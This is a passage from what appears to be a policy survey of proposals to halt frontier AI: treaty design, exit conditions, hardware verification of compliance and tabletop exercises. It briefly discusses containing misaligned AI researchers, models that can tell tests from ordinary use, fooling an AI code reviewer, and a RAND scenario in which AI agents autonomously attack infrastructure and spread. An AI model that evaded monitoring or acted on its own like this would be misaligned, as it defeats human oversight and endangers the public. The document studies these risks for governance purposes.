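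Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend theirs only as necessary. They think enforcement is possible because few researchers are critical. The leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, although about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. They model the law on the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would raise the same question about knowledge already spread across private companies.

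### Countries outside the agreement, and the use of force

Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member states. Members could trade chips fairly freely. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chip-making equipment, even between members, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

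Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object if Taiwan signed the treaty as a state. The draft therefore uses an approach from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

Enforcement begins with questions that a government must answer within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any member could take them against a country inside or outside the treaty, given credible evidence that work towards superintelligence was under way there. The member taking action would have to explain itself publicly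 and stop once the threat was gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They spell out the possible actions because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what to expect.

All this constrains small countries much more than the United States and China, the two that matter most. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of the whole council, so either country could block one on its own territory, and presumably also block a finding that it had broken the rules. To hold each other to the treaty, they would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on fear of what the other might do. Both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either accepting an attack on its data centres as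 legitimate because it had signed a clause allowing one.

### A path in stages

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft acknowledges that governments are unlikely to adopt it all at once. Scher and colleagues describe a slower route, which they present as a hypothetical, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Next, officials set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Then the two governments negotiate limits and test ways to check compliance. The full agreement takes effect only after these steps, and the world starts working on how to build superintelligence safely.

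Building trust this way takes time, and the draft treaty gets weaker with delay. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay lets chips spread and gives states more time to build secret facilities. A fixed training limit would also allow more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after four years a 10^24 FLOP run would produce a model as capable as one that took about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. That is well above the training compute of GPT-4, which in 2023 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP. Leaders who took the slow route would have to keep lowering the limit or accept a weaker halt.

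MIRI also lists events that might speed up progress toward an agreement, such as a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support for regulation, or policymakers recognizing the danger.

### When the limits should end

The draft's articles set no end date and no condition for ending the halt. Elsewhere in their report, Scher and colleagues suggest, without settling the details, that governments might relax the limits once researchers have solved alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and there is a cautious, globally monitored project to build it.

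*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight earlier arms control and environmental agreements. None specifies a goal that would end the whole treaty once reached. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the goal is met, so they offer little that an AI agreement could copy.

Finke grades seven possible conditions for relaxing the limits. He gives the most weight to accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the real danger even when companies try to meet it by any means available. He then considers sovereignty (how free a country remains to change its mind), verifiability, and precedent in earlier treaties, in that order of weight.

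| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None is stated | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed period ends | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| AI-related incidents stop | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
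| Safety research and preparedness advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties agree on a test later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Only progress in safety and preparedness scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes a test of how well a model resists misuse. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours on the test, and none got the model to give harmful answers in all ten cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits by mistake.

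A condition based on incidents has different weaknesses. Anyone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident on purpose, and the good behaviour of today's models is little evidence that stronger ones will behave well.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation to work out the exit conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. He acknowledges that this puts off the hardest part. Governments did something similar in 1985, when they agreed to study the ozone layer before agreeing on limits, although Finke's agreement would impose limits from the start.

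A country could also withdraw at four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because he imagines members reacting to an outsider that has just acquired enough chips to compete. If no outsider could compete, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, and the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment before leaving. These terms are a strong deterrent in theory, but Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted the sanctions and built a nuclear bomb.

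The two designs also differ in what happens when the United States and China disagree. Under the draft, the limits stay unless both agree to loosen them, so the more cautious country gets its way as long as the other doesn't leave. Under Finke's plan, the limits end unless both agree to extend them, which favours the less cautious country. A government unsure about the danger would find Finke's five-year plan much easier to sign. It would also know that its companies could spend the fifth year preparing to race, a weakness of fixed terms that Finke himself points out.

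### Plan S against Plan A

*AI 2040* has its own version of a halt, Plan S. One author thinks Plan S is worse than Plan A, because a halt might have to last for decades and his colleague estimates that a deal has only about an even chance of lasting ten years.

He also expects research to go much more slowly without capable AI systems. He thinks human researchers working at their normal pace might take hundreds or even thousands of years to solve alignment, but large numbers of fast AI researchers could do it much sooner. He says that if the world had paused before anyone invented the transformer, researchers might have had to discard most of what they learned.

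He puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-run Plan A, 50% with a crude compute cap, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal judgments, and none of them is for Plan S. The crude cap makes no exceptions for safety research because regulators can't distinguish it from capabilities research. A halt on MIRI's terms could make exceptions for safety evaluations, and would last as long as necessary instead of ten years.

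If half of all deals broke down, and a broken deal left the world no better off than no slowdown, the chance of a great future under Plan A would fall to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 58%, and the chance under the crude slowdown would fall to 35%. Plan A's advantage would shrink by half. It could shrink further, because he thinks a collapse could be worse than never having slowed down if companies had kept building data centres during the slowdown. The draft treaty reduces that danger, since the council could cap the production of new chips.

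People who favour a halt doubt that more capable systems would be safe to use for research. Eight months before Plan A appeared, Scher and colleagues argued this in response to AI companies that hoped to automate alignment research. The first AI systems to match human researchers, they argue, may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly. Stronger systems would have a better chance, but building them adds to the danger that the research is supposed to remove. The systems would also have to be either already aligned, or misaligned but contained well enough that people could still get honest work out of them. Scher and colleagues think each is unlikely and would be hard to verify. They accept that the approach might work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

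Plan A depends on a range of ability in which AI systems are capable enough to help but weak enough to contain, and it places the level of top human experts within that range. This may be right, but nobody has tested it, and a company could accidentally build a system above that range.

Scher and colleagues give another reason to stop early, which holds even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. As long as existing models can't do much AI research, inspectors only have to look for new training. Once they can, inspectors also have to monitor how people use them, which is more intrusive and might not be possible. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that they could advance AI research much. A year later, by Anthropic's own figures, AI systems were doing about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision.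 Governments that wanted a halt now would probably need controls on use that the draft leaves out.

Some people think nobody can ever build superintelligence safely. Plan A replies that more capable systems would produce better evidence of misalignment, and that the world could then move to a halt that was more likely to last. That is plausible for evidence found in a laboratory. But governments might not act until they saw real harm, and that harm would come from systems more dangerous than today's.

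### Objections to pausing at all

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their agreement. The world would go without useful AI, governments would gain powers they could abuse, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks, since regulators already impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for dangers hundreds of times less likely.

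The lost benefits could be very large. People would still have today's models and could build new AI for particular tasks, such as diagnosing disease, but they would have to wait for anything more generally capable. Finke assumes governments would expect unrestricted AI to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. If they were right, every unnecessary year of a halt would sacrifice substantial economic gains, which is another reason to want an accurate exit condition.

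Some people would prefer to keep developing AI and build defences against its misuse. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be enough, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. In computer security, defenders might eventually win, but Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI systems can attack critical infrastructure that nobody has yet secured.

A halt would also require governments to track chips, monitor training and keep watch on researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal limits and oversight by several countries. They argue that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk", because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might be unstoppable. But Barnett and Scher's table rates the risk of harmful lock-in as medium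 for both a halt and today's light-touch approach, and as high only for the US National Project. The argument is therefore strongest for someone who expects the present approach to turn into a national project, as Barnett and Scher do.

The United States also has more to lose than China. Finke puts its lead at about seven months, and a lead is valuable mainly because it lets a country build the next, stronger system first, which the agreement would forbid. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone, so no country would gain by being first. That should persuade officials who expect the superintelligence to be misaligned, but those who expect alignment to be easy would see the lead as a chance at enormous power. In return for giving up that lead, the draft offers the United States only what it also offers China.

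## Engineering studies of whether compliance could be verified

To verify a deal between the United States and China, inspectors would have to find the AI chips, learn what those chips are running, and check that researchers have stopped any work the deal forbids. Inspectors could start looking for chips almost at once, but much of the equipment for monitoring them exists only as designs, off-the-shelf parts or early tests.

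### Finding the chips

The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) and Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* both describe chips as a promising target for verification.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Companies make the most advanced chips in fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors could count the chips there and follow each one to its data centre. They could also track the specialised machines that print the circuits. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably prevent secret chip production for years.

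Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. Governments would first have to declare their data centres. Inspectors would then visit, check that a random sample of the listed chips was there, and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Owners would report every sale to a registry, which governments could set up in less than a year. None of this needs new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare (80,000 Hours interview, summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

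Satellites and electricity records can help to find sites that a government has not declared, without its permission. In March 2025 the largest AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. At that rate, 50,000 chips need about 75 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A thousand chips need only 1.5 megawatts and could be hidden among the world's tens of thousands of ordinary data centres. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect searches for secret sites to work only if small sites don't matter. They would rather track chips from the factory and use intelligence agencies to look for gaps in what a country has declared.

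A chip could also help to prove where it is. Servers around the world would send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in its place. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but nobody outside Nvidia can be sure that the key would stay secret if a government attacked the chip in its own laboratory.

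In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips with good enough security were at least two years away, and that replacing most of the old ones would take more than another year. A quicker option is to seal an existing chip in a tamper-proof box with a small secure processor. They estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But technicians can only fit the box to a chip they have already found, so it would keep track of known chips without revealing any missing ones.

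### Telling customer service from training

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. A halt would let companies keep running existing models for customers (inference) but not carry out large training runs, and the same chips can do both.

Measuring a data centre's power use is the least intrusive check. Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would work against a determined government, but thought it might if inspectors could briefly see the code. In a 2026 demonstration that supports their doubts, an AI system trained a small network so that a chart of its power use roughly traced the outline of a reclining man. An owner who can shape power use like this can probably make training look like something else.

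Limiting the connections between machines may be more effective. The racks of chips in a data centre constantly exchange updates to the model during training, but mostly send and receive text when serving customers. To restrict training while still letting the racks serve customers, inspectors could remove the fast links between them and slow down the rest, without seeing any of the owner's code. Scher and Thiergart considered this method especially promising and thought it would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

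A self-described non-expert who went through Plan A's verification proposals estimated what such a limit might do. A rack limited to 10 megabytes a second could still send ordinary text. But a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send. In normal training, the racks might exchange updates every ten seconds.

Some training methods need much less communication. The same reader extrapolated from one of these and estimated that the limit might slow training only about tenfold. That figure is very uncertain, because it comes from a much smaller model trained on 20 groups of machines, and a frontier data centre would have thousands. The limit would also have to be higher for a data centre that generates video, which would leave more room for training.

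The reader wanted to slow training by a factor of 1,000, based on how much compute could escape monitoring. If hidden chips made up 0.1% of the world's total, the optimistic end of Plan A's range, slowing the monitored chips by a factor of 1,000 would make them about as useful for forbidden training as the hidden ones. Slowing them further would achieve little. At Plan A's median estimate of 0.5%, a factor of 200 would be enough. Scher and Thiergart aimed for a factor of more than 100. A tenfold slowdown falls well short of all these targets, so inspectors would have to combine the limit with something else.

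One option is to wipe each rack's memory regularly and reload only approved material, which would erase anything the rack had gained from unapproved training. Amodo Design, a hardware firm, tested this, and its wipe took about 24 hours and still left around 110 terabytes untouched. That is far too slow, because in 24 hours a rack could receive most of a trillion-parameter update even at 10 megabytes a second. One Plan A author suggested keeping disk drives out of the racks, which might cut the time to 43 minutes, and hoped that other methods could reduce it to a few minutes.

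### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors could also check the work itself. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by MIRI researcher Cankaya, describes a system that would do this without taking any confidential data out of the building.

Devices called network taps would copy the traffic entering and leaving the machines and turn it into hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The inspectors would receive the hashes while the owner kept the data.

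Later, the inspectors would pick some of the hashes at random. The owner would have to load the matching data and a description of the work into a sealed set of computers on the site. The computers would confirm that the data matched the hashes, run the declared model on the recorded question, and compare the result with the recorded answer. If everything matched, the inspectors would learn only that the checks had passed.

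A verifier can distinguish serving customers from training because a model doesn't change while it serves customers. With the right software, it always gives the same answer to the same input. Plan A would list approved models and approved programs for running them. Racks training a model together would have to send each other updates to it, which no approved program would produce from a customer's question.

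Re-running everything would take as many chips as the original work, but re-running a small sample can be enough. Suppose the inspectors' computers have 1% of the data centre's compute, and re-running a computation takes ten times as much compute as the original run. They can check one computation in every thousand. If the owner slipped in 1,000 forbidden computations, the sample would have about a 37% chance of missing them all. With 5,000, the chance would be about 0.7%.

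A few thousand forbidden computations won't matter much as long as each one is small. A conversation of a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, is about two megabytes of input. Training on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, takes around a million times as much data and compute. An owner could split the training into conversation-sized pieces, but each piece would need a copy of the partly trained model. For a large model, that copy is 10 to 20 terabytes, millions of times the size of the conversation.

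A newer proposal uses these differences directly by limiting the input, output and compute of every computation. Inspectors might then be able to rule out training without seeing the owner's program. The reader who worked through Plan A's proposals found this promising but had not yet established whether it works.

Sampling is most useful against a government that wants to stay in the deal. Cankaya points out that a secret cheater has to avoid being caught even once, whereas an open enemy can attack as often as it likes. Cheating secretly is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss.

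All of this requires the second run to match the first exactly. A reader of the LessWrong version of Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, thought this would be a nightmare. Tiny differences in the order of calculations can change a result, so every program, library and chip setting would have to behave the same way in both runs, and any software update could change how they behave. Some companies don't let outsiders change the software involved. But two AI developers, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, already use exactly repeatable software for real training runs. Thinking Machines puts the loss of speed at about 5%.

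The objection is weaker for a halt, because companies would run a limited number of existing models. Plan A lets companies train new models under a rising ceiling, so inspectors would have to re-run parts of many different training programs that the companies would keep changing.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed computers. Such a proof shows that a computation produced a certain result without revealing anything else about it. In the Plan A reader's experiments with tiny models, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. The reader thought this might still be practical if inspectors asked for a proof of only one token in every billion. An owner could then send about a billion false tokens before expecting to get caught. The reader first estimated the hidden traffic at a few gigabytes and later corrected this to tens of terabytes.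 That is enough to move one partly trained model, but far less than a training run would have to move.

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

A government that opens its data centres to inspectors may reveal its companies' methods, its citizens' conversations with AI systems, or the work of its spies. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some kinds of agreement.

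The sealed computers that re-run the work are a weak point, because they have to read everything. If the inspectors supply them, the owner will worry that they are sending data out. Physical isolation might limit any leak to about a thousand bits a second, and at that rate a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to steal. But the same leak could carry almost 11 megabytes in a day, which is several thousand pages of text, and the description of a new training method can be much shorter than that.

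Harack and colleagues propose that the two governments jointly build and guard a data centre in which neither could see the other's data. It could use confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that lets people run a program on data they cannot see. They also describe a version that relies on devices in the network instead.

Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same advanced chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving components. Even with an electron microscope, an inspector would have little chance of finding the change.

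In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own computers, which check each other's results. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones. A splitter, for example, can be two glass fibres fused together, which anyone can examine under a microscope. It sends both sides identical copies of whatever leaves the inspectors' devices, so the owner can see that only the agreed hashes and verdicts are leaving. I find this more convincing than relying on a chip maker's promises, though the two approaches could also be used together.

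Companies would have fewer secrets to protect under Plan A, because they would publish their research anyway. One of its authors acknowledged that leaks from the inspectors' computers would be a bigger problem in a less open version of the plan.

### Accounting for every chip

To prove that no forbidden training run took place, inspectors have to account for nearly all the chips and for how those chips were used nearly all of the time.

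Even a small gap in what inspectors can explain could leave room for a large training run. If a data centre has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can explain 99% of the chips' work, the unexplained 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all the time. On the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, those chips could complete a training run at the treaty's upper limit in about 12 days. For that run to take two years, inspectors would have to explain 99.984% of the work.

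They would also have to show that no traffic bypassed the taps. Cankaya assumes constant monitoring of the cables, the fence and everyone who goes in or out, and sensors to detect hidden radio or sound signals. Random checks can confirm only that the recorded work was legal, so physical security is needed to confirm that the record is complete.

When a check fails, inspectors have to decide whether the owner cheated. A cosmic ray can change a bit in a computer's memory, and the hash will then fail to match just as it would if the owner had lied. Treating every error as cheating would soon make the agreement collapse, while accepting every excuse would let cheaters blame faulty equipment. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn how often innocent errors happen, then agreeing in advance on how far each investigation may go. The design of that procedure is still an open and partly political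 question.

### Checking that research has stopped

Monitoring chips is not enough if researchers can keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that banned research has stopped or to make that research harder to do. It leaves open which research a treaty should ban.

Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites a study of the ideas behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had come up with about half of those ideas using fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of that size, and the draft treaty would let people keep twice that much hardware without registering it.

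But ideas that work on eight chips often fail in a large model, and the most valuable ones may only prove useful at scale. A secret group would eventually want to test its ideas in a bigger data centre, and inspectors would be watching most of those. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs there for methods nobody had published before the ban. They would miss a secret group that used only its own chips, but that group would have much less compute.

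To detect secret projects, Scher puts most hope in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which governments could use immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, plus asylum for the whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search premises with an international warrant, because research usually leaves notes and files. Lie detectors would be less useful, since scientists haven't shown that they work reliably for screening.

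Inspectors would have access to much more evidence at companies that had declared themselves. They could station auditors there, review research plans in advance, and ask at least five employees from different departments to sign statements that no banned work was going on. Signed statements are inexpensive but wouldn't stop a determined cheater. Scher prefers to have AI systems read all the code and research documents, and call in a person only when they find something suspicious. Similar tools are already used to find bugs. Inspectors would still need to verify that the company had handed over all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

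Inspectors could also test new models to see whether they had improved more than the permitted inputs would explain. This could reveal that something was wrong without identifying the cause. Researchers can't predict a model's abilities well from its inputs, and some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would by itself cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative. Enforcers would also have fairly few people to watch, probably tens of thousands. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the threefold yearly gain in efficiency cited in the draft treaty would fall to between 1% and 12% a year. Progress might slow less than that, since the people most willing to break the law could include some of the best researchers.

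These estimates assume that people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project needs a capable model and some chips, but hardly any experts who might reveal it. Running a model also takes fewer chips than training one. Inspectors could scan what people ask AI systems to do, or allow chips to run only approved models, but both methods work only on monitored chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and thinks it will be worse if AI systems become good at research before governments sign an agreement.

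The risk of government abuse is low with a whistleblower hotline and much higher with software that records everything researchers do on their computers. Scher remains unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban on research, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

### What it would cost and when it could be ready

The equipment would be cheap compared with the data centres it monitors. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and taps on its much faster internal links about 0.2 to 1.5%. For a $7 billion data centre, that is less than $700,000 for the external links and $14–105 million for the internal ones. Kokotajlo expects the first round of verification hardware for Plan A to cost several billion dollars, and later equipment to add perhaps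 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

| Method | What it can reveal or prevent | Access it needs | State of the technology | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory checks and a chip registry | New chips going to unknown buyers | Factories and sales records | Available | Less than a year to set up a registry |
| Inspections of data centres | Missing or undeclared chips at known sites | Visits and cameras | Available | Mostly staff, and political resistance |
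| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared sites | No cooperation | Available | Weak against small sites |
| Location checks on chips | Chips that have moved | New chips, or a visit to fit old ones | In development | Two to three years for added devices, longer for new chips |
| Slower links between racks | Makes large training runs much slower | Cables, but no code | Parts exist | Minor changes to equipment |
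| Taps and re-running | Work that doesn't match its description | Cables and a sealed room on site | Parts exist, but not a proven system | Up to about 1.5% of a data centre's cost for taps, plus computers for re-running |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Work that doesn't match its description | Cables, but no private data | Small experiments | A million times the original computation |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | People who know about them | Available | Rewards and legal protection |
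| AI review of code | Banned research at declared companies | Code and research records | Needs adapting | Development of secure reviewers |

Estimates of how soon verification methods could be ready differ widely. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that inspections could begin at once but most of the more technical methods needed years of research. Harack and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but governments could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology in Plan A would take one to two years to develop.

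The estimates differ partly because they cover different work. Building new functions into chips takes years, since companies have to redesign the chips, make them and wait for them to replace the old ones. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install devices outside the chips, such as taps, in as little as several months. Plan A relies mainly on this kind of equipment. Its estimate of one to two years may also cover only development, while Scher and Thiergart added another year for production and installation.

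Harack and colleagues also worked on a harder problem. They assumed that companies could train models across many small data centres, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that inspectors would have to check even secret military work without learning anything about it. Plan A makes verification easier by publishing most research and starting with a ban on all large training runs. If Plan A had to protect every secret, I would expect its estimate to be closer to that of Harack and colleagues.

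For the devices to be ready for Plan A's opening stop in 2029, someone would have to start developing them in 2027 or 2028. If they weren't ready, governments could still use more intrusive methods. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology. But an American president might find it harder to accept Chinese inspectors walking through a data centre than a sealed box on a cable.

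Some of the development has started. Besides its test of memory wiping, Amodo Design has assessed the 17 engineering projects needed for taps and re-running. *Fides*, which presents an open-source software version of a tap, reports that four of the projects are active, six have not started and seven are not on track. The developer built the software to test the parts of the design that don't require new hardware. In April 2026 Cankaya was still calling for a first pilot, beginning with a data centre that only serves customers.

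Scott Alexander has recommended grants to organisations developing verification technology, and the Plan A team is connecting interested engineers with funders and companies. The company Tinfoil said in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A* that it wanted to work on auditing AI systems without exposing private data. But 13 of Amodo's 17 projects had not started or had fallen behind, so a timeline of one to two years looks realistic only if far more money and engineers arrive soon.

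## Tabletop exercises in which players could agree to a pause

Verification equipment is useful only if governments choose to sign an agreement and keep to it. One group of writers made those choices for everyone in the stories so far, but in a tabletop exercise, several people with different aims make them.

The organisers still write the opening situation and the rules, and a facilitator decides what happens when players try something unexpected. Games are therefore better at showing what people try to do than whether it would work.

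### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing the game Intelligence Rising in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play AI companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team takes up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and decides what its researchers will work on. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others chose, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results, often with dice, from each team's budget, diplomatic influence, military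 strength and cyber power.

The research leads through four levels to what the facilitators call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches it can deploy its system or wait. If the team deploys, a dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

Players agreed to slow down, or to build the final system together, in only a few games, and they often defected from those agreements. Some facilitators privately ask each party whether it will comply or try to defect, and tell it how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much work the players put into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of researchers defects. Asking the question may encourage this, because it presents cheating to every player as a normal move.

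Many of the races in these games end in last-minute talks, when one side is about to develop advanced AI. The two governments usually fail to agree on terms, and hurried agreements often collapse into cyberattacks or fighting in the closing minutes of the game. In quite a few games, the bloc that is behind attacks the leader because it fears living permanently under the winner's system. The facilitators came to believe that a deal must guarantee each government's autonomy after advanced AI arrives, but they don't know what would make the winner keep that promise once it no longer had to.

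Earlier pauses worked better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that games often ended well when players paused before anyone reached the final level, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". This is weaker evidence for a pause than it seems, because under the game's rules safety research improves the odds of a good ending, so a pause that leaves time for it is bound to help.

The players' own choices are more informative. No team in any of these games delayed deploying a finished system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about the risks, and company teams had spent earlier turns explaining them to governments. But several teams often reach the final level on the same turn, so a team that waited might have let a rival deploy first and lost the game. Pausing before the final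 level is less risky for a team because it gives up only some research.

Governments were also slow and easily distracted. When they took strong action on AI safety early, they sometimes moved on to other goals in later turns. They rarely prioritized auditing the companies. American elections, which happen every two turns, often wrecked agreements when power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, a risk that Plan A would also face.

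Government control of the companies helped, especially when it came with an international agreement. This gives some support to the reader who thought Plan A had overlooked a takeover of the AI companies. But only a few games had both government control and an agreement, and in some of those the agreement still collapsed because of one side's deception.

### The Singapore Agreement

A published account of one online game, which Gruetzemacher facilitated for five players, shows how an agreement can fail. The American team spent about six years of game time working on a treaty to stop most work on more capable AI. The players called it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they negotiated. Under its terms, the United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research. The talks survived a naval clash near Taiwan because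 China had to back down to keep them going.

The treaty had no inspectors, and it didn't cover the companies that the facilitator controlled, which kept working. It also didn't stop the race for cyber power. A team can win outright by staying three points ahead of everyone else in cyber power for a round, and China had been building its cyber power in secret since the first turn. One draft included a Chinese promise not to hack, but the player for China left that line out of the next draft, and the American player signed in a hurry without noticing.

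When China came close to winning, an American player told Alphabet that Washington would ignore the company's research into cyber weapons, which the treaty forbade. Alphabet went further and openly started work on human-level decision-making, a step towards the final level. Its player reasoned that if anyone was going to build such a system, it should be the company that had done the most safety research. The Americans had already used both their actions that turn and had about two minutes to decide how to respond.

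In one exercise, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. A new American president responded with nuclear weapons, but a Chinese-led coalition won. The coalition spent years checking its AI before deploying it. A dice roll determined that the AI was safe, and China imposed communist rule on the world.

Real treaty drafters worry about two of these weaknesses, the missing inspectors and the companies outside the treaty. Other turning points had more to do with the game's rules. Alphabet's player had wanted to work in secret but didn't understand the rules for secret moves. One of the American players also noticed that under the rules either one team won or everybody lost, so the player had pursued the treaty only because cooperation seemed like a good thing. A government that expected to share the benefits of a pause would have more reason to keep it.

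The player for China had expected the others, who came from an AI safety training programme, to be kind and to want a happy ending, and had asked for the role to exploit that. A lone author could have invented this strategy, but in the exercise the American team did not anticipate it.

### RAND's exercises for American officials

RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises in which everyone advises the American president and nobody plays China. The exercises can show whether people with government experience would look for a deal, but not whether two governments would reach one.

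Each exercise in the "Day After AGI" series lasts two hours. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. The 10 to 16 participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, held over two months from spring 2025. Its figures add up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. All 11 people in the fourth run had worked in government, compared with one of the 12 in the third.

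The scenario opens with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the participants learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world, are taking over factories, and don't communicate.

At first the participants argued mostly about who was to blame, because the best response depended on the attacker. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war that called for a show of force to deter China from moving on Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. While they were unsure, the participants preferred steps that made sense in either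 case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over.

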